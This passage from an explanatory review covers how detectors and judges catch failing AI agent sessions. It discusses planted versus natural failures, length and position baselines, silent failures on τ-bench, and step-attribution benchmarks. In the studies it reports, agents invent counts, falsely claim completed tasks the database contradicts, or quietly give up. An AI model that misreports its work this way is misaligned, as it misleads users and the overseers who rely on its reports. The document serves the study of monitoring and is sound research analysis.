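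The person planting the failure can therefore raise or lower recall by choosing where to put it. At the same false-alarm budget, Dubey's recall was 38% on sessions with Gemini and 57% on sessions with a local model doing the same task. The Gemini sessions had a median of four steps left after onset, and the local ones had eight. Among sessions with similar numbers of steps left, recall was almost the same, at 53% and 56%.

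### Failures that nobody planted

Dubey also ran 30 sessions without planted failures, at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Eleven of them failed. In seven of these the agent stopped without an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed in material that its sources didn't support.

The detector caught one of the three invented counts, which gives a 95% interval for recall of 6% to 79%. The detectors' AUROCs for ranking failed sessions above healthy ones were between 0.31 and 0.42. If these compare the 11 failures with the other 19 sessions, random scoring would give an AUROC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95% of cases. The detectors may therefore be no worse than guessing, but these AUROCs give no evidence that they are better.

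This may be partly because an agent that gives up early leaves few steps over which the running sum can grow. A five-line rule that checks whether the last step is empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven of those sessions. The detector's alarms on the other sessions are hard to use because it flagged 36% of healthy sessions, even after Dubey refitted it on healthy sessions at the same high temperature.

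Dubey then planned a larger study of invented figures and committed to the design and analysis before collecting data. The plan required at least ten cases to score the detector, but the 55 sessions produced only two, so Dubey makes no claim about how well the detector finds invented figures.

This was the right decision. With two cases, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and even catching both would give a 95% interval of 34% to 100%. Catching ten out of ten would have raised the lower end to 72%. At the observed rate of two cases in 55 sessions, collecting ten would take about 275 sessions. Because Dubey had set the minimum beforehand, the result could not influence whether two cases seemed like enough.

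Dubey also provoked the agent into inventing figures, which produced 26 cases but left only two healthy sessions in that collection, too few to fit the detector. A separate rule that recomputes totals from the tool results caught all 26. That result applies only to the rule and to provoked cases, so it doesn't fill the gap left by the study.

### Why a ranking can transfer when a threshold does not

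Suppose four healthy sessions score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four bad ones score 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. A threshold of 4.5 catches three of the bad sessions with no false alarms. Now suppose another agent writes longer outputs, which triples every score. The order is unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.94, but the old threshold now flags three of the four healthy sessions. If the scores had fallen to a third instead, the threshold would flag nothing.

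A detector can also have a good AUROC but poor recall even if its scores keep their scale. AUROC compares bad sessions with all healthy ones, while recall at a 5% budget depends on how they compare with the highest-scoring healthy sessions. A failure that lasts two steps may raise a session's score above the typical healthy score, which improves AUROC, but not enough to reach the top 5%.

Dubey tested the echo-state detector on 1,111 healthy and 771 failed sessions from AFTraj-2K, a collection from *AgentForesight* (2026), which is about warning of failures while agents are still running. The detector had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy sessions. If it did flag 5% of healthy sessions, flagging 5% of all sessions at random would have caught about as many failures. But Dubey doesn't give the false-positive rate on this collection,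 so the threshold may have been too high and flagged fewer healthy sessions than intended.

The short time left after onset explains much of the low recall. In 61% of the failures, the session ended within three steps of onset, and the detector caught none of these. Only 53 failures had nine or more steps left. The detector caught 27 of them (51%), out of about 37 catches in total, while the Mahalanobis detector caught 17%.

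On ATBench, a set of sessions labelled safe or unsafe, the detector's AUROC was similar, at 0.779, but it caught only 31% of the unsafe sessions. Recall was 51% for actions that used more permissions than they should have, and 4% for inaccurate information. Someone choosing a detector by AUROC would have expected nearly the same performance on both collections.

Moving a detector to another model can also ruin its ranking of sessions. Dubey fitted the detector on sessions from Qwen2.5 7B and ran it on sessions from Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and planted faults. It flagged 75% of healthy sessions, and its AUROC was 0.527, almost the same as guessing. A new threshold could have reduced the false alarms but couldn't have improved the AUROC.

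After Dubey refitted the detector on healthy Llama sessions, AUROC rose to 0.885. The earlier problem was therefore that the detector had been fitted to the wrong idea of normal behaviour for Llama, not that the Llama sessions were unusually hard to score. A plausible mechanism is that the detector uses only the largest of its three sums. If Llama's ordinary output is always surprising in one group, that group's sum dominates every session and hides the signal in the others.

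Fixed rules don't have this problem, because they aren't fitted to normal behaviour. Dubey wrote checks that recompute a stated total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made all the required calls. Without any changes, they caught all 110 failures in another set of Llama sessions and flagged none of the 10 healthy ones. With only ten healthy sessions, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 26%. The checks also work only on tasks with a total or a list of required calls.

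### What a detector can learn from the planting

AFTraj-2K is new to Dubey's detector, but many of its failures are also planted. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, count 108 planted and 55 natural failures in its official test set. They tested a word classifier that looks at each turn in isolation. It found the faulty turn in 66% of the planted failures and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read all the turns so far, found it in 48% and 55%, respectively. Both score 50.3% overall because the test set's mix of planted and natural failures happens to cancel out these differences.

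Task type confounds this comparison, because all the coding failures in that test set are planted, while most failures in tasks with tools are natural. Among the tool tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on planted failures shrinks to 12.5 points, and the interval includes zero. The evidence is clearer in Who&When Pro, which plants each of its errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step and then letting the agent continue.

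In one of the systems in that collection, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted step. A baseline that ignores the content and always picks the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of 311 sessions. Small language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. When the team added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, because they had learned where the text stopped.

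In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built TrajBench, a much larger collection of planted failures, to train a detector. They took successful sessions from an existing dataset and altered one step in each, usually in the middle, by inserting false reasoning, a wrong tool call, a needless loop or a signal that the task was already complete. A language model then continued the session from the altered step. The collection has 31,742 altered sessions, each paired with its successful original.

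Human reviewers checked 500 sessions and agreed with the type of error in 96.2% and its location in 94.5%. The labels are therefore mostly accurate. But a detector could get many of them right without understanding the errors, in several ways:

- the steps after the alteration come from a different language model, whose style may differ from the original's;
- an inserted loop or detour makes the session longer than its original;
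- most alterations are in the middle, so the middle is a good guess for where the error is;
- the healthy sessions have all passed a filter for sound reasoning, so they may look tidier than ordinary successful ones.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that models were guessing. Models scored about 71.5% on locating the error, but often gave the correct step number without identifying what was wrong there. The team therefore also required models to reproduce the faulty content approximately. Under this stricter measure, their fine-tuned detector, TrajAD, scored 53.75%, and the same model without fine-tuning scored 5.54%.

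TrajAD told bad sessions from healthy ones with 82.9% precision and 82.5% recall. Half the sessions were bad, so if both figures refer to the bad sessions, the false-positive rate is about 17%. At those rates, precision would fall to about 20% if only 5% of sessions were bad. TrajAD did nearly as well on household tasks when Liu and colleagues left those tasks out of its training. This is some evidence that it learned more than the details of each task, but the same procedure produced the errors in every task, so TrajAD could also have been detecting traces of that procedure.

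Length is an even more obvious clue in Advani (2026), *Trajectory Guard*. GPT-5 made the bad sessions by inserting one to three invalid steps into healthy ones. If GPT-5 changed nothing else, the longer session of each pair would always be the bad one. The detector reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on this data, but Advani acknowledges that relying on GPT-5's errors risks circularity. The two outside collections that should address this risk contain only bad sessions. The detector's recall of 86% and 92% on them is hard to interpret, because a detector that flags every session would reach 100%.

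*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes five conditions for using planted failures as evidence. The fault must match a documented type of failure, and a baseline that uses only traces of how the fault was planted must not find it easily. Planted and clean sessions must otherwise look alike, the labels must not depend on a detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. The team's first set failed the second condition because a simple baseline found the mark left by the edit every time. The second set doesn't have this mark but still hasn't met all five conditions, so the team uses neither set as evidence.

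A planted failure can also match the detector too closely. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) studies agents that extract data from technical datasheets, and its detector checks whether the agent used certain tools. The planted faults withheld exactly those tools, and the detector caught all 50. The paper describes this recall as "by construction" and claims it only for faults of that kind.

Natural faults may differ in kind from planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared 258 sessions with planted faults in data systems to 60 sessions built around ten real incidents. The two sets had no fault type in common (the total variation distance between their mixes of types was 1.0, the maximum), yet the tested models ranked in the same order on both. Ten incidents are too few to describe natural faults in general, but an engineer would have learned little about recall on these ten from recall averaged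 over the planted types.

False alarms are easier to check on real data because doing so doesn't require planted failures. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), on tools that fail without reporting an error, ran its detector on recorded responses from real tools. The detector fired on 0.80% of the responses held out for testing, compared with 1.39% on clean synthetic workflows. Some of the alarms on real responses were for real failures, so the false-positive rate there was probably below 0.80%.

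## Silent failures, and how much session length alone predicts

In most of the failures that Dubey didn't plant, the agent stopped without an answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study similar failures, called silent failures, in which the agent misses its goal but reports no error and answers fluently. In one example, an airline agent looks up a customer's details and politely transfers the customer to a human without making the booking change the task required.

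The paper's best detector reads the agent's internal activations and has an AUROC of 0.787. Using only the number of steps in each session gives an AUROC of 0.716.

### The final database as the label

The sessions come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where a language model plays a customer and the agent serves that customer with airline or retail tools. *τ-bench* labels each session by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state an annotator specified. If the agent announces a refund that isn't in the database, the session counts as a failure.

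Naagarajan and Streif used Llama-3.1-8B as the agent and ran 165 tasks four times each.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 154 | 46 | 200 |
| Retail | 442 | 18 | 460 |
| Total | 596 | 64 | 660 |

Like other outcome labels, this one can misrepresent behaviour. Some tasks require no change to the database, for example when a customer asks for a ticket change that the rules forbid. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. The Llama agent passed 23%, so some of its 46 airline successes may be sessions in which it gave up on a task where doing nothing was correct. Flagging those sessions would count as a false alarm.

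### Calibration on trusted successes

Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Just before each of the agent's actions, Naagarajan and Streif record 4,096 of them from the model's final layer. They calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each number over the steps of trusted sessions, meaning sessions known to have succeeded. A step with activations $h_{t,j}$ then gets the score

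$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_{t,j}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}, \qquad d = 4096$$

An ordinary step scores about 1, and a session gets the score of its most unusual step. Similarly, the text detector turns the agent's messages into one vector per session and measures that vector's distance from the average vector of the trusted sessions.

The paper calls this method label-free because it needs no examples of failure, but someone still has to find out which sessions succeeded, and a silent failure is easy to mistake for a success. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of such mistakes on an earlier set of 165 sessions by adding failures to the 21 trusted ones. When failures made up 30% of the reference, the activation detector's AUROC hardly changed (0.842 to 0.849), while the text detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They think this is because most steps of a failed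 session are still normal, whereas the text detector's single vector includes the wording of the hand-off.

All four of these AUROCs are somewhat too high, because the team compared each successful session with a reference built partly from that session. Leaving each session out of the reference before scoring it lowers the activation detector's AUROC from 0.842 to 0.781 and the text detector's from 0.857 to 0.805. The results below for the 660 sessions use this leave-one-out method.

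### Activations against length

| Detector | AUROC, all sessions | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 | – | – |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The cycle detector reimplements the method by George and colleagues. Its check for repeated calls found any repetition in only 27.2% of the failed sessions, since an agent that stops early has little time to loop.

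Session length is the baseline for a detector because counting steps takes almost no effort. If a detector does no better than length, analysing the session's content has not improved its predictions. It may even be measuring length indirectly. The activation detector uses the highest score from any step in a session, and a longer session has more chances to produce a high one.

To remove the effect of length, Naagarajan and Streif fit a straight line that predicts each session's score from the logarithm of its transcript length. They subtract the prediction and calculate AUROC from what remains. The activation detector's AUROC drops from 0.787 to 0.679, so it measures more than transcript length, although length accounts for part of its advantage.

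This correction may be too weak, because it uses transcript length when step count predicts failure better, and because it fits one line to both domains even though length relates to failure differently in each. It may also be too strong. If giving up makes a session short, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of what the detector should find.

As another check, Cho and colleagues added length to the structural features from their finite-state machine, and the AUROC stayed at 0.790. But that would also happen if those features already contained the information about length.

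The activation detector's lead over step count is 0.071 overall, but only 0.014 on airline tasks. Nearly all of the lead comes from retail tasks, where 18 sessions succeeded. Each task was attempted four times, so those 18 successes could come from as few as five tasks. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.473 on the 115 retail sessions in the earlier set, of which only five succeeded. The paper reports significance tests against transcript length and text similarity, but none against step count.

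Naagarajan and Streif also tested the detector on seven sets of arithmetic and finance questions, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. Activations predicted these failures better than transcript length did on four sets, equally well on one and worse on two.

### What pooling hides

On airline tasks, failed sessions tend to be longer than successful ones, but on retail tasks they are slightly shorter, so the pooled AUROC of 0.640 for transcript length describes neither domain. The direction can also vary among coding tasks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) looks at tasks where a coding agent submitted a fix in all five attempts and was wrong every time. Sessions tended to be shorter on these tasks, although the correlation was weak (−0.26).

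Pooling also changes which sessions AUROC compares. Pairing each of the 596 failures with each of the 64 successes gives 38,144 pairs, and 61% of them compare an airline session with a retail session. Since 96% of retail sessions failed, compared with 77% of airline sessions, a rule that flags every retail session and no airline session has an AUROC of 0.73. That is higher than the score of every detector in the table except internal activations, even though the rule can't distinguish between two sessions from the same domain.

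The activation detector scores about the same in each domain, so its result doesn't depend on this effect. Pooling has the opposite effect on the text detector, lowering its AUROC below its score in either domain. The activation detector leads the text detector by 0.236 on the pooled sessions, but by only 0.089 on airline and 0.182 on retail.

The same problem arises between tasks within a domain. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each session by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 sessions. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score. Such a predictor can help someone decide which tasks to give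 the agent, but not which session to stop.

In two of their larger collections, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks. In the sessions that Naagarajan and Streif collected, each success has at most three failed attempts at the same task to compare it with, so at most 192 of the 38,144 pairs (0.5%) compare attempts at the same task. The paper doesn't report AUROC for those pairs alone, so some of the 0.787 AUROC may come from recognising hard tasks.

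Classifiers trained on activations may be predicting failure from session length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers on a coding agent's activations after one, three, five and ten turns. When tasks were pooled, three simple measures of length predicted failure better than the best of these classifiers, by 0.029 to 0.093 AUROC. Within tasks, the length measures had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, and the activation classifiers averaged 0.513. In some tests, the activations also encoded session length almost perfectly.

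These results don't directly contradict the 0.787. Naagarajan and Streif score finished sessions, which include the point where the agent gives up, while the coding classifiers used ten turns at most. Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task would show how much of the activation detector's score depends on task difficulty, but this would require many more tasks with both kinds of attempt.

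The choice of when to score a session can also let its final length affect the result. Cho and colleagues tested a classifier a quarter of the way through each session, but a live monitor can't locate that point because the final length isn't known yet. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and got an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that showed about as much of the session. Final length alone gave 0.614, so much of the apparent early warning came from information about when the session would end.

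### A judge that called almost every session a failure

Naagarajan and Streif also gave each transcript to Mistral-Small-24B and asked for a failure score from 0 to 100. It returned 100 for 640 of the 660 sessions, including all 64 successes, and 0 for the other 20. Scores this uniform can't rank sessions, so the team asked for a yes/no verdict instead and used the probability the model assigned to the "failed" answer as the score, which produced 642 different values.

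The judge still labelled 99% of sessions "failed". Its AUROC was 0.433 (95% interval 0.358 to 0.501), so it ranked sessions no better than chance and possibly slightly worse. But its accuracy would be about 90%, because 90% of the sessions really had failed.

The judge had only the transcript, and a successful session can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. A judge that could inspect the database might do much better, but its task would be different and easier. The result also comes from just one model with one prompt.

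The text detector's performance depended on which model played the customer. Its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with Qwen2.5-32B, though the agent generated its replies in the same way. The activation detector's AUROC was 0.781 with GPT-4o and 0.810 with Qwen2.5-32B. The text detector reads only the agent's messages, so its AUROC probably changed because the agent writes differently to different customers.

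The size of this drop is uncertain because the sets contain only 21 and 13 successes, and the second has 15 fewer retail sessions. On airline tasks alone, the text detector still scored 0.745 with Qwen as the customer, which suggests that pooling the two domains caused part of the drop. Even so, a text detector tested with simulated customers may not work equally well with real ones.

### Precision when failures are rare

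At a false-positive rate of 10%, Naagarajan and Streif calculate a precision of 0.25 if 5% of sessions fail, and 0.06 if 1% do. These figures are enough to recover the recall. With precision $P$, false-positive rate $F$ and prevalence $\pi$, rearranging the odds formula gives

$$R = F \times \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At 5% prevalence, the implied recall is 0.10 × (0.25/0.75) × 19, or 0.63. At 1%, it is 0.10 × (0.06/0.94) × 99, again 0.63. The results agree because the two precisions were both projected from the same recall and false-positive rate. Nobody tested the detector on a set of sessions where only 5% or 1% had failed.

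| In 1,000 sessions | Hits | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 failures | 32 | 95 | 18 |
| 10 failures | 6 | 99 | 4 |

The recall comes from the earlier 165 sessions, not the 660, and from a detector that combines activations, text and tool errors. That detector made 91 hits and 2 false alarms. Its precision was high, at 97.8%, mainly because 87% of the sessions had failed. The false-positive rate of about 10% is based on only 21 successful sessions, 2 of which were flagged, and its 95% interval runs from 3% to 29%. If only 5% of sessions failed, precision could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 55%.

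Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank sessions for human review, not replace it. The projection supports this: with 50 failures in 1,000 sessions, a reviewer who opens the 127 flagged sessions finds 32 of the failures, while 127 sessions chosen at random would contain about six. If the detector stopped sessions automatically, it would interrupt about three sessions without a failure for every one with a failure.

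The projection also assumes that recall stays the same when failures become rare. This is doubtful, because an agent that fails 5% of the time is much better than one that fails 90%, and its failures may be harder to spot. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models and found that failures were generally less predictable in stronger ones. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

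Many of the failed sessions also weren't entirely silent, since a tool had returned an error at some point. Excluding those sessions leaves a pooled set of 73 failures and 62 successes, on which the activation detector's AUROC is 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720). Naagarajan and Streif call this the honest main result for failures with no surface signal.

This evidence about agents that give up comes from two customer-service domains and mostly from one family of models. Other agents succeeded too rarely for their successful sessions to serve as a reference. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, succeeded in only 3 of its 50 airline sessions.

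### False success in a larger collection

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies false success, in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows it did not. Advani counts a hand-off to a human as an honest failure, so many of the silent failures described above would not qualify as false successes.

The main collection has 9,876 sessions from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these, 1,730 are failures according to the database. Advani sorts these failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion or admit failure, which gives 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human check of 200 failures matched this sorting in 91.5% of cases.

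Unlike the activation detector, Advani's detector learns from labelled examples of failure. It uses the words and word pairs in a session to distinguish false successes from real ones. Its AUROC is 0.940 when the same tasks appear in training and testing and 0.825 when they don't, so part of the higher score probably comes from recognising tasks. When Advani trained the detector on airline sessions and tested it on retail, or the reverse, AUROC averaged 0.665.

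Advani also compared the detector with the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the same share of flagged sessions.

| Share flagged | Detector recall | Detector precision | Judge recall | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The judge's higher precision in the last two rows is not directly comparable with the detector's, because the two test sets have very different prevalence. Precision times the share flagged equals recall times prevalence, since both give the share of sessions correctly flagged. In the 10% row, this gives a prevalence of 7% for the detector's test set and 45% for the smaller set on which Advani tested the judge. At 7% prevalence, the judge's precision at the same threshold would be about 11%.

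None of the five judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 with any of five prompts. Adding the task specification didn't help the best judge, which scored 0.632 with it and 0.640 in its best condition without it. This evidence is broader than that of Naagarajan and Streif, who tried a single judge and prompt.

Advani reports similar results on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and record whether they believe they succeeded. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.537, but all 200 sessions in that test had failed. The agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the rest, but the judge was asked whether the agent had completed the task. A perfect judge would therefore answer "no" every time with equal confidence and have an AUROC of 0.5. The detector's 0.953 on AppWorld also comes only from failed sessions, so it doesn't show that the detector can tell a false success from a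 real one.

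## Naming the step that went wrong

When a detector flags a 50-step session, someone still has to find the mistake. Some detectors therefore name the step that went wrong, and scorers test them on sessions in which people have marked the errors. These scores need a baseline too, because on one set of sessions a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time.

### One decisive step per failed session

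*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed sessions in which several agents take turns working on a task. The tasks are questions that require searching the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of the sessions, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

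Each session has one labelled step, the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if session $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same session with a correct action at step $t$, nothing changed before it, and the later steps adjusted to follow correctly. The label is then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

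Three experts judged from the logs what would have happened in the corrected sessions, without running them, and visited the websites that the agents had used. They divided the sessions among themselves and marked 15% to 30% of their own annotations as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and each expert checked another's work. The annotation took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per session.

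The paper charts how often the experts initially disagreed, but only on the uncertain cases, so it is unclear how often two experts working separately would pick the same step. This matters because a detector can't be expected to agree with the labels more often than a second expert would. The instructions are also somewhat ambiguous, because the formula defines the label as the earliest decisive error, while the annotators are described as selecting the most severe mistakes, which may come later.

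### Every error in a session

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) marked every error they could find in each session, not just one. Their 148 sessions come from a team of web-research agents and a single coding agent. The logs are divided into spans, each recording one operation, such as a model or tool call, so one step can contain several spans. Four annotators with software engineering experience went through the spans in order and recorded the type, evidence and severity of each error. They found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans. There are more than 20 error types, including "Resource Abuse", which covers repeated tool calls.

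To measure agreement, machine-learning researchers reviewed 63 sessions and changed the labels on about 62 of 1,141 spans, or 5.4%. Deshpande and colleagues consider this high agreement, but the reviewers were revising existing labels, which usually produces fewer differences than labelling from scratch, and most spans contain no error. If errors were as common in the reviewed spans as in the whole collection, about 330 of the reviewed spans contained an error, and the reviewers made nearly one change for every five such spans. In the coding sessions, a third of the changes concerned Resource Abuse, the error type that matters most for a loop detector.

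*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports inconsistencies that remained after the review. In one session, an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators placed this error on the tool's span at steps 4 and 5, but on the model's span at steps 6 and 7. In another session, they gave one span two labels, "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", for the same skipped search.

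### Exact, near and joint matches

In this invented session, an agent has to find out how many members a club had in 2024.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches the club's website | finds the annual report |
| 2 | opens the report | a table of members by year |
| 3 | notes the 2023 figure as the one for 2024 | 310 |
| 4 | drafts an answer | "310 members" |
| 5 | submits the answer | wrong |

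The annotators label step 3 and give the type as "misread a tool result". Four detectors would score as follows:

| Detector's answer | Exact step | Within one step | Exact step and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, misread a result | right | right | right |
| Step 3, invented a fact | right | right | wrong |
| Step 4, misread a result | wrong | right | wrong |
| Step 5, misread a result | wrong | wrong | wrong |

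Allowing a distance of two steps would make all four answers right, because it covers the whole session. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues report near matches only on the longer, hand-designed sessions. Even there, the allowance helps random guessing. If an answer may be up to $k$ steps away, at most $2k+1$ steps count as right, so a random guess succeeds at most $2k+1$ times as often as with exact matching. The last column below applies this limit to the paper's random baseline of 4.16%. The other columns are for GPT-4o, which either read the whole log at once or went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found.

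| Allowed distance | Whole log | Step by step | Random guess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 18.1% | 29.1% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 33.6% | 45.8% |

Random guessing would score below these limits, because an error near the start or end of a session has fewer steps around it. Still, the wider window could explain much of the rise from 4.4% to 43.1%, so a score for near matches should come with a random-guessing baseline for the same distance.

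Joint credit, which requires both the right place and the right type, is more complicated when a session has several errors. Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of reported error spans that match an annotated span, and joint accuracy as the share that match in both span and type. Both are forms of precision, so missed errors don't lower them. Suppose step 5 of the invented session also has a labelled error. A detector that reports only step 3, with the right type, has a joint accuracy of 100%. A detector that reports both errors correctly but adds a false one has a joint accuracy of 67%, although it found more of the labelled errors.

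The rule for marking where a loop occurs can also penalise early detection. Deshpande and colleagues instruct the detectors to mark repeated tool calls at the last occurrence and all other errors at the first. In the coding session at the start of the report, where the agent reran a failing test at steps 4 to 6, the expected answer would be step 6. A detector that flagged the loop at step 5 would be more useful but would get no credit under exact matching.

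### The first scores and the highest ones

Zhang and colleagues' best method for naming the step that went wrong was right in 14.2% of cases, averaged over the two parts of Who&When. Their best method for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5%. GPT-4o named the agent more accurately when it read the whole log, but usually named the step more accurately when it read less at a time. All three methods they tried named the step correctly in almost none of the longest sessions.

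Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model in the original TRAIL tests. The highest scores since then appear to come from Madvil and colleagues at the company Deepchecks, who tested their own system. The system uses GPT-5.4 to assess each span separately, checks the whole session for problems such as repeated calls, and uses a language model to translate the results into TRAIL's error types.

| Detector | Research: span | Research: span and type | Coding: span | Coding: span and type |
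|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole log | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks system | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The last two rows give the best evidence that splitting up the log helps, because both use the same model. Also, 6% of the research sessions and 23% of the coding sessions were too long for GPT-5.4 on its own, so its scores leave those out. But the size of the gain is hard to judge without knowing how many of the annotated spans each detector found.

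GPT-5.4 surprisingly scores lower than the older Gemini model on location. Deshpande and colleagues don't give a formula for joint accuracy, so the two teams may have counted matches differently. Madvil and colleagues' definition would give a detector that flagged every span a location accuracy of about 39% on the research sessions and 19% on the coding sessions, the shares of spans with an error. Those scores are higher than GPT-5.4's with the whole log, but far below the Deepchecks system's.

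### What position alone can score

Naagarajan and Streif apply the same kind of check to collections with one labelled step per session. They compare each detector with three rules that read nothing and always name the first, middle or last step. Positional lift is the detector's accuracy minus that of the best rule:

$$L = \text{accuracy of the detector} - \text{accuracy of the best positional rule}$$

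For example, always naming the first step is right in 20 of the 126 algorithm-generated sessions in Who&When, or 15.9%. RAFFLES, a system in which a language model reasons about where the fault lies, is right in 65, or 51.6%, so its lift is 35.7 percentage points. Choosing the best of three rules on the same sessions used for scoring slightly favours the rules, so Naagarajan and Streif also choose the rule on one half of the sessions and score it on the other. This rarely changes the result much.

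The table lists some of the collected published results. AgenTracer-8B is a small model trained for this task, and CHIEF is another system tested on Who&When.

| System | Sessions | Accuracy | Lift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | algorithm-generated | 51.6% | +35.7 | 25 to 46 |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the correct answer | algorithm-generated | 42.9% | +27.0 | 16 to 37 |
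| Best original method | algorithm-generated | 25.4% | +9.5 | −1 to 19 |
| CHIEF | hand-designed | 29.3% | +17.2 | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | hand-designed | 27.6% | +15.5 | 2 to 29 |
| Best original method | hand-designed | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to 7 |

Published accuracies on the algorithm-generated sessions range from 12.5% to 51.6%, so some methods do worse than always naming the first step, while others do clearly better. The choice of rule also matters, because always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best original method. RAFFLES would still beat that rule by about 26 points.

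The baseline for random guessing is less certain. Zhang and colleagues put it at 19.1% on the algorithm-generated sessions, and Naagarajan and Streif put it at 12.0%. These sessions average 8.7 steps, which fits the lower figure better.

Position matters much more in the customer-service sessions from τ-bench, where agents mostly give up. Naagarajan and Streif used the most unusual internal activations to detect failures, and tested whether the same activations could identify the labelled step.

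| Agent and domain | Failures | Always last | Activations | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 96% | 12% | −85 |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% | −35 |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% | −36 |

GPT-4o also did worse than the last-step rule on all three sets. The detectors may have understood the sessions despite these negative lifts. When an agent gives up without doing anything irreversible, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. A judge looking for the root cause may reasonably choose an earlier step. When Naagarajan and Streif explained their convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy on the 8B airline sessions rose from 41% to 85%.

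### Testing whether a decisive step exists

A label based on a convention can't show whether the agent's action at the labelled step made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif test this by restoring the database to its state after each step of a failed session and applying the correct actions from there. If those actions still produce the required final state, the task was recoverable at that point. The decisive step is the first one after which the correct actions no longer produce that state.

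Suppose a customer wants to cancel one of two bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one at step 3. If the tools can't restore a cancelled booking, no later action can correct the database, so step 3 is decisive. If the agent instead only looks up the bookings and transfers the customer to a human, the session fails but has no decisive step, because the correct cancellation would still work after the last step.

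Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step in this sense, with 56 of 154 on airline tasks and 10 of 442 on retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif then scored the positional rules on 38 failures that had one. The best rule was right 44% of the time, against 43% for random guessing in these short sessions. The large advantage of naming the last step therefore came from labelling the point where the agent gave up.

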